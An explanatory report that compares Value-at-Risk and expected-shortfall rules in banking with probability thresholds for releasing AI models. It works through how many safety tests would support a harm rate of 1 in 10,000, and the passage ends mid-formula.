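# Value-at-Risk rules and AI release thresholds: limiting the probability of unacceptable actions when firm and regulator disagree

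## What a Value-at-Risk rule and a release threshold each ask for

Banks and their regulators use Value-at-Risk (VaR) to measure how much a portfolio could lose in a bad stretch of trading. A VaR rule limits the probability of a loss above a set amount, but doesn't rule one out. For instance, a bank with a portfolio of shares, bonds and currencies might have to show that the probability of losing more than $20 million over the next ten trading days is at most 1%.

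A regulator could apply a similar rule to artificial intelligence, letting a company release a model only if tests support the conclusion that fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses end in an unacceptable action. An unacceptable action is anything the rule treats as a failure whenever it occurs, such as giving out working instructions for a nerve agent or deleting a user's files without permission. Like the bank rule, this one limits the probability of the bad event rather than forbidding it outright, and somebody has to estimate that probability from limited evidence.

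### The bank rule

Suppose a bank's risk model takes today's portfolio and generates 1,000 equally likely versions of the next ten trading days. The possible losses and their probabilities make up the loss distribution, and the rare large losses form its tail. If the eleventh-largest loss is $20 million, then ten of the 1,000 versions have larger losses, so the probability of losing more than $20 million is 1%. This $20 million loss is the portfolio's VaR at the 1% level, which bankers also call the 99th percentile.

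In symbols, let L be the loss, ℓ a stated size of loss and α the highest probability the rule allows. The requirement is

P(L > ℓ) ≤ α.

A requirement of this form is a chance constraint. VaR is the smallest ℓ that satisfies it, so the inequality holds exactly when VaR is at or below ℓ. Bäuerle and Chen (2023), in *Optimal investment under partial information and robust VaR-type constraint*, state the rule in terms of wealth. Their institution must have a probability of at least 1 − α of finishing the period with a minimum sum or more, which is equivalent to capping VaR at starting wealth minus that minimum. If α is zero, the institution must guarantee the minimum, and if α is one, it faces no constraint.

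Banks have been allowed to calculate these numbers with their own models since the 1990s. In 1993 the Basel Committee, where national bank supervisors agree on common standards, proposed a standardised method for measuring market risk, and the industry asked to use in-house models instead. The Committee agreed, according to its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996), provided that banks computed VaR daily, at the 99th percentile, for a price shock equivalent to ten trading days, using at least a year of historical data. The newer Basel standard bases the capital charge on expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst α share of outcomes. In the example above, expected shortfall at the 1% level is the average of the ten worst losses. The Committee's *Internal models approach* requires banks to compute expected shortfall daily over the worst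 2.5% of outcomes, but does not prescribe a particular type of model.

Adoption of the revised Basel market-risk standards has been slow. In October 2025 the Basel Committee reported that they were in effect in nearly 40% of its 27 member jurisdictions. The EU has deferred its version several times, most recently to 1 January 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Delegated Regulation on market risk prudential requirements for EU banks* (2026). Britain is delaying the new internal-model requirements to 1 January 2028, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Draft SI the Capital Requirements Regulation (Market Risk Transitional Provision) Regulations 2026* (2026). US regulation still requires banks to calculate VaR with internal models and, under the eCFR's *Stressed VaR-based measure*, to repeat the calculation using the same models with stressed inputs. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's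 vice chair for supervision, testified on 1 December 2026 that the Fed expects to finalise its Basel III rules shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

The 1996 rule set no fixed ceiling on a bank's VaR, which is important for any comparison with AI. A bank could run any VaR it could back with capital, meaning funds that absorb losses before depositors and other creditors suffer. The required capital was the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average daily VaR over the preceding sixty business days. For a bank with a steady VaR of $20 million, that comes to $60 million. A bank with $60 million of capital available for market risk therefore had to keep its VaR at or below $20 million, so the rule still imposed a chance constraint. The bank could double every position, and with it every possible loss, if it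 found another $60 million of capital.

### The release rule

The central quantity for an AI model is its harm rate, θ, the unknown probability that one use of the model produces an unacceptable action. The release threshold, τ, is the highest harm rate at which the rule allows release, which is 1 in 10,000 in the example. The company runs n tests before release, and users then use the model N times, where N is normally far larger than n. A model exactly at the threshold would still produce about 100 unacceptable actions in a million uses.

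Other industries have used numerical limits like this for decades. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, use the term "risk threshold" for a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that an organisation will accept. Their examples include American aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A limit on the harm rate is a crude risk threshold, because severity affects only which actions are listed as unacceptable, and every action on the list then counts the same.

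When Koessler and colleagues wrote, AI companies that had set limits had mostly set them on capabilities, meaning what a model is able to do, rather than on the probability of harm. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled, but they regard estimates of AI risk as too unreliable to decide a release on their own. They advise using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. The unreliability of these estimates is a serious objection to the 1-in-10,000 rule. It probably matters most for harms such as a terrorist attack that a model makes slightly more likely, where the path from the model to the harm is long and nobody can run it as a test. Unacceptable actions are easier to count, at least if testers can recognise them and the tests resemble real use. Even so, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, still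 find no stable scientific consensus in the field, and they point out that most AI-specific risk standards predate general-purpose models.

This report examines VaR as an analogy for AI release thresholds, not as a description of AI law. As quoted by Koessler and colleagues, the EU AI Act requires measures for general-purpose models with systemic risk to be proportionate to the risks and to account for their severity and probability. That wording sets neither a size of loss nor a maximum probability of exceeding it. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an illustration, chosen because it is easy to calculate with.

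### Frequency and belief

"Probability" has two meanings in these rules, and the difference is easy to lose.

A harm rate of 1 in 10,000 is a long-run frequency. If uses of the same kind continued indefinitely, the share ending in an unacceptable action would approach 1 in 10,000. The bank's 1% can also be read as a frequency. A year has about 25 separate ten-day trading periods, so a bank whose model is right should see a loss beyond its ten-day VaR about once every four years.

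But nobody knows θ. When a company's engineers conclude from their tests that the harm rate is probably below 1 in 10,000, "probably" expresses a degree of belief about a number that is already fixed, given the model and the way people will use it. The rate is either below the threshold or above it. A release rule that takes this second kind of probability seriously needs a further number, the allowed doubt, δ. It is the highest probability, given the test results, that the harm rate is above the threshold and the regulator still permits release:

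P(θ > τ | test results) ≤ δ.

This has the same form as the bank's inequality, with the harm rate in place of the loss. But the AI company is uncertain about the model it has built, whereas the bank is uncertain about what markets will do over the next ten days.

A prior is a probability distribution over the harm rate before the test results come in. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the distribution after the results, by shifting weight towards the rates that made those results more likely. In a toy case, the harm rate is either 1 in a million or 1 in 1,000, and the company considers the two equally likely. It runs 5,000 independent tests and sees no unacceptable action. The probability of this result is 99.5% if the rate is 1 in a million and 0.67% if it is 1 in 1,000. The company's belief in the higher rate therefore drops from 50% to 0.67%, and if the allowed doubt is 1%,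 the company may release the model.

A regulator who started out 90% sure of the higher rate, and who accepts every one of the same tests, ends at 5.7% and would refuse. About 4,600 clean tests are enough to satisfy the company, while the regulator needs about 6,800. (Real cases are harder than this, because a harm rate can also lie just above the threshold, where a few thousand tests barely tell it apart from an acceptable one.)

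The firm and the regulator disagree because they hold different beliefs, not because either has miscalculated. The firm's belief F and the regulator's belief R are probability distributions that they use to judge the same model. Bäuerle and Chen explain why such a gap should be common in finance. The firm has its own information, while the regulator may have to rely on outside information such as industry-wide measures. In their model, the unknown is the extra return that a share offers per unit of risk, and the investor updates a prior over a list of possible values by the same rule as in the toy case. They also consider a cautious regulator who imposes a robust constraint, which is a chance constraint that must hold under every belief in a stated set.

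In the toy case, a rule that requires "fewer than 1 in 10,000" is ambiguous, and its two readings lead to opposite decisions. The phrase could refer to the predictive probability that the next use goes wrong, which is the average of the two rates weighted by the regulator's posterior. This is about 6 in 100,000, so it meets the threshold. The phrase could also refer to the true rate, and the regulator has more than five times the allowed doubt about whether that rate meets the threshold. A rule can also avoid priors by using an upper confidence bound, a limit that testers compute from the results by a method that covers the true rate in a stated share of repeated experiments, such as 95%. The 95% is again a frequency that describes the method, not the probability that this particular model is safe.

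### The two rules side by side

The table takes the bank rule in its Basel form and the release rule in the simple form of the example.

| | Value-at-Risk rule | Release threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What is uncertain | The portfolio's loss over the coming days | The model's harm rate, a fixed but unknown number |
| Whose probability counts | The bank's, from a model that its supervisor has approved | Open: the firm's belief, the regulator's belief or a prescribed statistical method |
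| What happens on a breach | A bank short of capital must put this right at once; too many losses beyond VaR cost a trading desk the use of its own model | The firm may not release the model |
| How often outcomes are seen | Every trading day | In the n tests, and after release only when somebody notices and reports a failure |
| Can the firm pay instead of refraining? | Yes, by holding more capital | No, unless the rule provides for it |

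The entry on breaches covers two events. In the first, a bank holds less capital than its risk requires, and the Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk* (RWA stands for risk-weighted assets) obliges the national authority to ensure that the bank takes immediate measures. In the second, a trading desk loses more in a day than its VaR for that day. One such loss is not an offence, because a correct model at the 99th percentile should produce two or three in a year of 250 trading days. Supervisors learn from the number of these losses, which is counted in a backtest, a comparison of earlier risk estimates with actual results. A desk with more than 12 such losses in 12 months must switch to the standardised method.

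An AI regulator has nothing as convenient, because a trading loss appears in the bank's own accounts by the evening, while an unacceptable action may take place in a private session with a user who wanted it and has no reason to report it. Capital is even harder to carry over to AI. A bank's capital absorbs losses before its creditors do, so a bank that takes more risk and holds more capital has at least roughly made up for the risk. An AI company's money can compensate victims afterwards, but it doesn't make the next unacceptable action less likely, and for the worst actions on the list compensation may be of little use.

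Two questions follow. First, given a limit on the probability of a large loss, what harm rate should a regulator allow for a model that faces N uses, how many tests would it take to support that rate, and what does translating the limit into a harm rate leave out? Second, how can the regulator make the limit affect what the firm does? A constraint binds when the firm would have chosen differently without it. If the firm supplies a favourable enough estimate, a strict-looking limit may never bind. A regulator who believes R for good reasons then needs a way to make the firm act as though R counted, even while the firm still believes F.

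## What a limit on the probability of a large loss controls, and what it leaves out

A VaR limit is equivalent to a chance constraint, and the proof takes two lines if VaR is defined as the smallest amount x for which P(L > x) ≤ α.

- If P(L > ℓ) ≤ α, then ℓ is one of the amounts that qualify, and VaR, the smallest of them, is at most ℓ.
- If VaR ≤ ℓ, then every loss above ℓ is also above VaR, so P(L > ℓ) ≤ P(L > VaR) ≤ α.

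Any weakness that economists have found in the one is therefore a weakness of the other.

Chance constraints are older than VaR. Charnes and Cooper (1959) set out a method for planning under uncertainty in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, which grew out of a problem with heating oil. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recall in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* that Standard Oil of New Jersey needed a schedule for making, storing and distributing the oil when demand depended on the weather. They first modelled the weather as an opponent in a game, but it seemed wrong to plan as if the weather could foresee their decisions. The company's policy was to supply everyone, yet in some winters demand would exceed what it could supply. This had happened several times, and each time extraordinary measures outside the company's control had relieved the crisis. The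 planners therefore wrote the policy as a requirement that had to hold almost all the time, and looked for the cheapest plan that met it.

The plan worked only because somebody else dealt with the worst winters. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, compared chance-constrained programming with stochastic programming with recourse, which also counts the cost of whatever has to be done after the uncertain event. They judged chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Charnes and Cooper (1983), in their *Response*, answered that the critics had got their own simple example wrong, and Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984), in their *Reply*, called that point tangential. Whoever was right about the example, the limit P(L > ℓ) ≤ α includes no cost for what happens when L exceeds ℓ. A planner can add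 such a cost to the objective, but a regulator who sets only the limit leaves the firm to decide how much those cases matter.

### Severity and splitting

Suppose a regulator sets ℓ at $5 million and α at 1%, and a company submits two AI models. The first causes a loss of $10 million with probability 2% and otherwise no loss, so it fails. The second causes a loss of $1 billion with probability 0.9% and otherwise no loss, so it passes. The expected loss is $0.2 million for the model that fails and $9 million for the model that passes.

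The second model's VaR at the 1% level is zero because the probability of any loss is below 1%. It would still be zero if the possible loss were ten times larger. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, give the example of "naked" options, which a trader sells without holding anything to cover them. These carry a very small chance of an extremely high loss, which VaR may not register. They also see an advantage in this property. Analysts often have only poor estimates of the most extreme losses, and VaR is statistically more stable because it doesn't depend on them. The bank and its supervisor can therefore measure VaR more reliably, but this doesn't protect whoever bears the loss.

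The limit also depends on what the regulator treats as one unit. Suppose the company sells the second model as two separate products that fail independently of each other. Each product passes with a probability of 0.9%, but the probability that at least one of them fails is

1 − 0.991² = 1.79%,

which is well over the limit. With ten such products it would be 8.6%.

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposes four properties that a measure of risk ought to have. One is subadditivity, which means that the risk of two positions together is never more than the sum of their separate risks. VaR lacks this property, because each of the two products has a VaR of zero but the pair has a VaR of $1,000 million.

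The obvious fix is to apply the limit to the total. Charnes and colleagues distinguished individual chance constraints, which apply to each requirement separately, from joint ones, which apply to all of them at once. A regulator who knows there are two products could also limit each one's probability of failure to 0.5%. The chance of at least one failure would then be at most the sum of the two, 1%, whether or not the failures are independent.

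However, a joint constraint oddly favours a company whose products fail together over one whose products fail independently. If both products share a flaw and always fail together, the probability of a failure stays at 0.9% and the pair passes, although a failure would lose $2,000 million. If they fail independently, the pair is rejected. The expected loss is $18 million in both cases.

### What a firm does under the limit

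These examples take the losses as given, but a firm can partly choose its losses and will choose differently once a limit applies. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out the best choice for a firm that trades shares and bonds until a fixed date. The firm maximises the expected utility of its final wealth, and it dislikes risk because each extra dollar is worth less to it than the one before. The VaR constraint requires final wealth W to reach a floor m with probability at least 1 − α.

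The firm can choose in advance how much money it will have in each state of the market, but dollars cost more in some states than in others. Let ξ be today's price of a dollar delivered in a given state, divided by the probability of that state. If a state has a probability of 1% and a dollar there costs 2 cents today, ξ is 2. This ratio is high in a crash, because money is scarce then and people want insurance against it, and low in a boom.

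An unregulated firm with starting wealth w₀ and logarithmic utility (a standard choice) ends with w₀/ξ, so it has less money in the states where money is dear. Under the VaR constraint, the solution has three regions:

- In good states, where ξ < ξ₁, the firm ends with k·w₀/ξ.
- In intermediate states, where ξ₁ ≤ ξ < ξ₂, it ends with exactly m.
- In the worst states, where ξ ≥ ξ₂, it again ends with k·w₀/ξ.

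The boundary ξ₂ is the value that ξ exceeds with probability α. The factor k is below one when the constraint binds, because the firm has to pay for the floor in the intermediate states with wealth from all the other states. The boundary ξ₁ is the value of ξ at which k·w₀/ξ falls to m.

Basak and Shapiro plot a case with a floor of 90% of starting wealth, an α of 1%, a horizon of one year, an interest rate of 5% and a market price of risk (the extra return on shares per unit of risk) of 0.4. For a firm that starts with $100 million, their formulas give a k of about 0.89 and the following outcomes.

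| State of the market | Probability | Final wealth, unregulated | Final wealth under the VaR constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 62% | Above $101 million | Above $90 million, and 11% less than unregulated in each state |
| Intermediate | 37% | $45 million to $101 million | $90 million |
| Worst | 1% | Below $45 million | Below $40 million |

The constraint reduces the firm's probability of finishing below $90 million from 28% to 1%. But in that 1% of cases, the firm ends up poorer than it would have been without the rule.

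The reason is that every breach counts the same. To get one percentage point closer to the required 99%, the firm can raise its wealth to the floor in a mildly bad state, where ξ is 1.2, for about $190,000. In a crash where ξ is 2.5, the same percentage point costs about $1.4 million, because each dollar costs more there and the firm is further below the floor. The firm therefore buys the cheaper protection and leaves the worst states uninsured, up to a total probability of exactly α. As a result, it never finishes between $40 million and $90 million. In the uninsured states, ending at $39 million breaches the constraint just as much as ending at $20 million, so the firm gains nothing under the rule by limiting the damage.

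The three regions don't depend on logarithmic utility. In Basak and Shapiro's model, firms with different attitudes to risk and starting wealth would all abandon the same states. Bäuerle and Chen find the same three regions even when the regulator judges the constraint by its own belief, although the boundary of the worst region then shifts.

The limit also changes how the firm trades before the final date. When the market has fallen far enough that the firm may end up in the worst region, it puts more of its wealth into shares than an unregulated firm would, hoping that a recovery will carry it back to the floor. If the market falls further, it gives up and goes back to investing as an unregulated firm does.

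For the range of risk aversion, horizons and values of α that Basak and Shapiro tabulate, the regulated firm's worst-state losses below the floor are between 1% and 10% larger than the unregulated firm's. The increase is fairly small, and I would put more weight on its direction than on its size. The result is a theorem about an ideal firm. Basak and Shapiro suggest that it could help to explain the heavy losses of some banks and hedge funds in August 1998, but they don't test this against those firms' trades.

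Other models give mixed results. Basak and Shapiro assume that prices move without sudden jumps. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* finds that the possibility of jumps pushes the investor towards insuring every state, which eases the problem, but that an investor who underestimates the jumps will break the constraint. Danielsson, Jorgensen and de Vries (2000) give a similar warning in *Risk Management and Regulation in Incomplete Markets*. In one of their models, a direct limit on risk can lead a bank with government-insured deposits to take more risk when it chooses between risky lending projects. Results for the market as a whole also differ. In Basak and Shapiro's model, firms under a VaR constraint make share prices more volatile in falling markets, whereas Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices and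 the volatility smile*, find that they tend to reduce volatility.

### The counterpart for AI

If an AI developer behaved like this firm, its remaining failures would be concentrated in rare, severe cases. This is an inference from a model of investors, not a finding about AI developers.

The release threshold of 1 in 10,000 allows 100 unacceptable actions per million uses. Suppose a model starts with 300 per million, of which 220 delete files and 80 give usable instructions for a weapon. The developer could pass by reducing the file deletions to 20 and leaving the weapon instructions alone. Without a threshold to meet, the developer might have spent the same engineering time reducing the weapon instructions to 40. Compared with that outcome, the rule would have cut total failures from 260 to 100 but doubled the severe ones from 40 to 80.

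The inference depends on how hard each kind of failure is to prevent. In Basak and Shapiro's market, the worst states are always the most expensive to insure, so the firm leaves them uninsured. The same may not hold for AI. A filter that blocks all detailed questions about nerve agents might be easy to build, while teaching a model never to misread an instruction about files might be very hard. In that case the developer would fix the severe failures first. The danger is greatest where severe failures are also hard to find and fix, for example when they appear only after a long and skilful attempt to get around the safeguards. The rule gives the developer no added reason to fix a severe failure before a mild one, though other concerns, such as its reputation or lawsuits, may.

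### Expected shortfall and limited liability

The usual remedy is to limit expected shortfall (ES) instead. In symbols,

ES_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u du,

where VaR_u is the VaR at level u. Averaging VaR over every level from zero to α gives the average loss over the worst α share.

For the model that loses $10 million with probability 2%, the worst 1% of outcomes are all losses of $10 million, so ES at the 1% level is $10 million. For the model that loses $1,000 million with probability 0.9%, the worst 1% consists of 0.9 percentage points at $1,000 million and 0.1 at zero, so ES is $900 million. A regulator who capped ES at $20 million would pass the first model and reject the second, the opposite of the result under the chance constraint.

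ES is also subadditive, meaning that the ES of several products together is never more than the sum of their separate ES. The two independent products have an ES of $900 million each and $1,008 million together. A regulator can therefore set a limit on total ES and divide it among the products, and the total will stay within the limit however the failures are related. VaR limits cannot be divided this way, because two products that each have a VaR of zero can have a combined VaR of $1,000 million. But the regulator still has to consider the products together. A separate cap of $950 million on each product would allow both, although their combined ES is above $950 million.

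ES at a given level is never below VaR at that level, so a firm that keeps ES at or below ℓ also satisfies the chance constraint. Firms can also handle it more easily in their planning. Sarykalin and colleagues give an equivalent formula,

ES_α = min over c of { c + E[max(L − c, 0)]/α },

which lets a firm choose a portfolio under an ES limit with standard linear programming, while VaR is relatively difficult to optimise. The price is that ES can rule out plans that the chance constraint would allow. A 0.9% chance of losing $6 million satisfies the original rule with ℓ at $5 million, but its ES is $5.4 million. *Conditional Value-at-Risk Approximation to Value-at-Risk Constrained Programs* (conditional VaR is another name for ES) calls it the best approximation of its kind that errs on the side of caution, but notes that the resulting plans sometimes perform poorly.

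Basak and Shapiro tested a close relative of ES. They capped the expected amount by which the firm falls short of the floor, weighted by state prices:

E[ξ · max(m − W, 0)] ≤ ε.

Under this cap, a deeper shortfall uses up more of the allowance, so the firm partly insures the worst states instead of leaving them uninsured. It has more money in those states than an unregulated firm would, and it never invests a larger fraction of its wealth in shares than that firm does. With logarithmic utility, a three-month horizon and an α of 5%, worst-state losses under the VaR constraint are nearly twice those under a cap of 1% of starting wealth. In many of the other calculated cases, they are two to ten times as large.

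ES is difficult to measure because it averages the worst outcomes and so depends heavily on a few extreme ones. Sarykalin and colleagues warn that ES may do worse than VaR on new data if analysts have modelled those extremes badly. To use ES, an AI regulator would also have to put a number on the severity of each kind of failure, as it would for a threshold on expected harm.

The remedy also may not work on a firm with limited liability. Basak and Shapiro's firm cares about all of its assets, whereas Chen, Stadje and Zhang (2020), in *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall in non-concave optimization*, consider a firm whose owners receive only what remains after the debts are paid. If the firm owes $100 million and ends with $90 million, the owners get nothing, just as they would if it ended with zero. Without regulation, the owners' best plan is a gamble that leaves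 the firm with no assets in the worst states and uses the money saved to earn more in the good ones.

Chen and colleagues impose a VaR constraint on this firm and, separately, the same kind of cap on expected losses that Basak and Shapiro used. Both reduce the probability of default. The firm meets the cap by defaulting in fewer states, but its assets are still zero when it does default. For every α, some cap ε therefore produces the same investment strategy. In their numerical example, a VaR constraint with an α of 1% is equivalent to a cap of 1.70% of starting wealth, and an α of 5% to a cap of 6.82%.

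The equivalence holds as long as the regulator's floor is not too far above the firm's debts. In the same example, it holds for floors up to twice the debt, and Chen and colleagues say that regulators usually set the floor at or near the debt itself. With a higher floor, the two constraints lead to different strategies, but neither removes the gamble completely.

VaR and ES limits can also produce the same strategy without limited liability. Chen and colleagues report that Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008) found this can happen even when a firm cares about all its assets, if it has to recalculate its risk continuously as it trades. Armstrong and Brigo (2019) showed that neither limit restrains certain risk-seeking investors at all, provided that their losses can grow without bound.

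An AI company's owners are in a similar position if one of its models could do more damage than the company is worth. They would lose the company, and no more, whether the damage was ten times its value or a hundred times. A limit on average severity might then change the company's behaviour much less than Basak and Shapiro's results suggest, unless the owners also have to bear more of the damage.

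## What a set of safety tests can establish about a harm rate

Suppose that testers draw prompts from the same mix that users will send, that each test result is independent of the others, and that the model behaves the same under test as in real use. The number of unacceptable actions in n tests is then like the number of heads in n tosses of a heavily biased coin. Even under these assumptions, which favour the tester, a rule that the harm rate must be below 1 in 10,000 is incomplete until it specifies which test results are good enough.

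### Three readings of "below the threshold"

The easiest way to interpret the results is to pass the model if the point estimate, the number of unacceptable actions divided by the number of tests, is below τ. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, give the example of an organisation that accepts a system because its estimated risk score is 0.18 and the limit is 0.25. The example omits how far the true score could be from 0.18, although another of their templates requires a risk rate that meets the limit within a confidence interval.

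A stricter reading requires the upper confidence bound to be below τ. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) applies it to an evaluation tool that might admit components it should reject. The tool made no such error on 20 components, which gives a 95% upper bound of 13.9% on its error rate. The tolerance, fixed in advance, was 20%, so the tool passed. The paper adds that this doesn't show the tool to be free of false positives.

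The remaining reading allows some doubt, but the posterior probability that θ exceeds τ must be at most δ. Unlike the other two, it needs a prior.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) lets developers choose between the first two readings. The paper concerns uplift, which is how much a model adds to someone's ability to cause harm. Developers may check whether the mean uplift is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of its confidence interval is. If the interval overlaps the threshold, the paper recommends a larger sample.

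The choice matters a great deal when harm is rare. The table applies all three readings to a threshold of 1 in 10,000. The last column uses a flat prior, which treats every harm rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

| Test result | Point estimate, per 10,000 | 95% upper bound, per 10,000 | Posterior probability that θ is above τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 1,000 | 0 | 29.9 | 90% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 41% |
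| 0 in 30,000 | 0 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4% |

All four results pass on the point estimate, as would a single test with no unacceptable action. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, ten times the threshold, has a 37% chance of producing no unacceptable actions in 1,000 tests. A developer who is allowed to use the point estimate can therefore satisfy the rule by testing very little.

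With an allowed doubt of 5%, the other two readings agree on every row, but this is because the prior is flat. A flat prior is very pessimistic, though it looks neutral, because it gives the model only a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting the threshold before testing starts. The company in the earlier toy case needed far fewer clean tests because it started with a 50% chance and considered only two rates that were far apart.

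### What a clean result proves

If the harm rate is θ, a single test goes well with probability 1 − θ, and n independent tests all go well with probability (1 − θ)^n. This probability falls as θ rises. So if a model exactly at the threshold would produce a clean result at most 5% of the time, the same is true of every worse model. The regulator needs an n large enough that

(1 − τ)^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − τ).

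For small τ, ln(1 − τ) is close to −τ, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so n has to be about 3/τ. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Equivalently, after n clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to public safety benchmarks. AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model produces no harmful responses to any of them, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. The same result on the largest of the eight suites Kaur examined, which has 2,100 prompts, gives a bound of 0.14%, or 1 in 701.

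Kaur uses the term "false certification" for a clean result from a model that does have the harm rate being tested for. To keep the probability of false certification below 5%, testers need 299 prompts for a rate of 1 in 100 and 29,956 for a rate of 1 in 10,000. AdvBench has enough prompts for the first rate but not the second. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce a clean result on AdvBench 94.9% of the time, so a clean result is almost no evidence of whether a model meets that threshold.

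A company that can automate its tests can manage nearly 30,000 of them. The harder problem is that a model that meets the threshold can still fail the tests. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 20,000, half the threshold, has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 tests without an unacceptable action. To have a 90% chance, a model needs a harm rate of about 1 in 284,000, roughly 1/28 of the threshold.

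A regulator can soften this by allowing one unacceptable action, but must then raise the number of tests to about 47,400 to keep the upper bound at the threshold. If the developer fixes the fault and tries again, the count should restart, because the earlier tests were of a different model. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), engineers likewise take a nuclear reactor's protection system offline after a failure, fix it and begin a new sequence of tests.

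### How much a clean result should change a belief

An upper bound shows which rates would make the result surprising. It doesn't tell a regulator how far to revise its belief. For that, Kaur compares two hypotheses, an elevated harm rate θ₁ and an acceptable rate θ₀. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under θ₁ divided by its probability under θ₀, and for a clean result it is

LR = [(1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)]^n.

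Multiplying the prior odds of the elevated rate by LR gives the posterior odds. A ratio near one leaves the belief where it was.

This example uses AdvBench's 520 prompts and sets θ₀ to half of θ₁. If θ₁ is 1 in 100, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.07, so someone who initially gave the elevated rate a 50% probability would lower it to 7%. If θ₁ is 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 43.5%. If θ₁ is 1 in 10,000, it falls only to 49.3%.

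More tests help, but the budget limits how much. Kaur uses "evidential ceiling" to mean the most that a single result can shift the odds, given the number of tests the developer can afford. With 100,000 independent tests and θ₀ again at half of θ₁, a clean result can cut the odds by a factor of about 150 when θ₁ is 1 in 10,000. When θ₁ is below about 1 in 72,000, it can't halve them. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

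Kaur also compares a clean result with a single observed failure and finds that, when the elevated rate is 1 in 100, the clean result is stronger evidence by a factor of 1.4. This is correct but easy to misread, because a single failure also favours the acceptable rate in this case. With 520 prompts, the elevated rate would produce about five failures and the acceptable rate between two and three. Kaur notes that a single failure favours the acceptable rate whenever the elevated rate is above about 2.7 in 1,000. Below that, a failure favours the elevated rate, and a clean result outweighs it only when the elevated rate is between about 1.3 and 2.7 in 1,000. At 1 in 10,000, a failure carries 26 times as much evidence as a clean result.

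How much evidence is enough depends on the costs of error. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model costs C times as much as delaying a safe one for no reason. Releasing is the cheaper choice on average when the posterior odds of the elevated rate are at most 1/C, so the likelihood ratio must satisfy

LR ≤ 1/(C × prior odds).

This also fixes δ, the allowed doubt, since odds of 1/C are a probability of 1/(C + 1). If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay, δ is about 1%. Kaur calculates that a regulator who starts from even odds then needs 915 clean tests at a rate of 1 in 100, and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000. By the same formula, a regulator who starts 90% sure of the elevated rate needs about 136,000 at 1 in 10,000.

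However, a model with the acceptable rate of 1 in 20,000 would have only a 1% chance of completing 92,097 tests without a failure. A sensible rule would instead count the failures and compute the likelihood ratio from them. Each failure doubles the ratio in this example, because the elevated rate is twice the acceptable one. After 300,000 tests, an acceptable model would typically have about 15 failures, and its likelihood ratio would be close to the required 0.01. Distinguishing a model at the threshold from one at half the threshold therefore takes roughly ten times as many tests as the rule of three suggests.

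All of this assumes the regulator can state prior odds for two particular rates. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when tests produce few or no failures, the posterior depends heavily on details of the prior that the assessor may be unable to justify. Both that paper and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) address this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what they are prepared to defend, such as being 80% confident that the failure rate is below some figure. The method then uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among all those that fit the statement.

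For the release rule, a reason to expect a harm rate well below the threshold is therefore much more useful than a vague belief that the model complies. If a regulator can say only that it is 80% sure the rate is at or below the threshold, the worst case has 80% of the probability exactly at the threshold and 20% just above it. Clean tests can't distinguish these two rates, so the regulator stays at 80% however many the company runs. If the regulator is instead 80% sure the rate is below 1 in 100,000, about 17,300 clean tests make it 95% sure that the rate is at or below the threshold, even in the worst case. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the corresponding worst case for the predictive probability that software will run without failure in future.

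Testers can also get more evidence from each test. In Kaur's illustration, which uses invented rates, a red-team campaign (experts trying to make the model misbehave) succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts do at a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, even five failed campaigns would provide slightly less evidence than that. A high success rate against unsafe models is therefore useful only if the campaign succeeds much less often against acceptable ones, which few testers measure. A campaign also counts as one test however many prompts the experts try, because each attempt builds on the last. It tests whether a skilled person can get the harmful output at all, which is somewhat different from measuring what share of uses will produce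 it.

### Related prompts and imperfect judges

Test prompts are seldom independent. Developers often write a few templates and generate many variants of each, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides n by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

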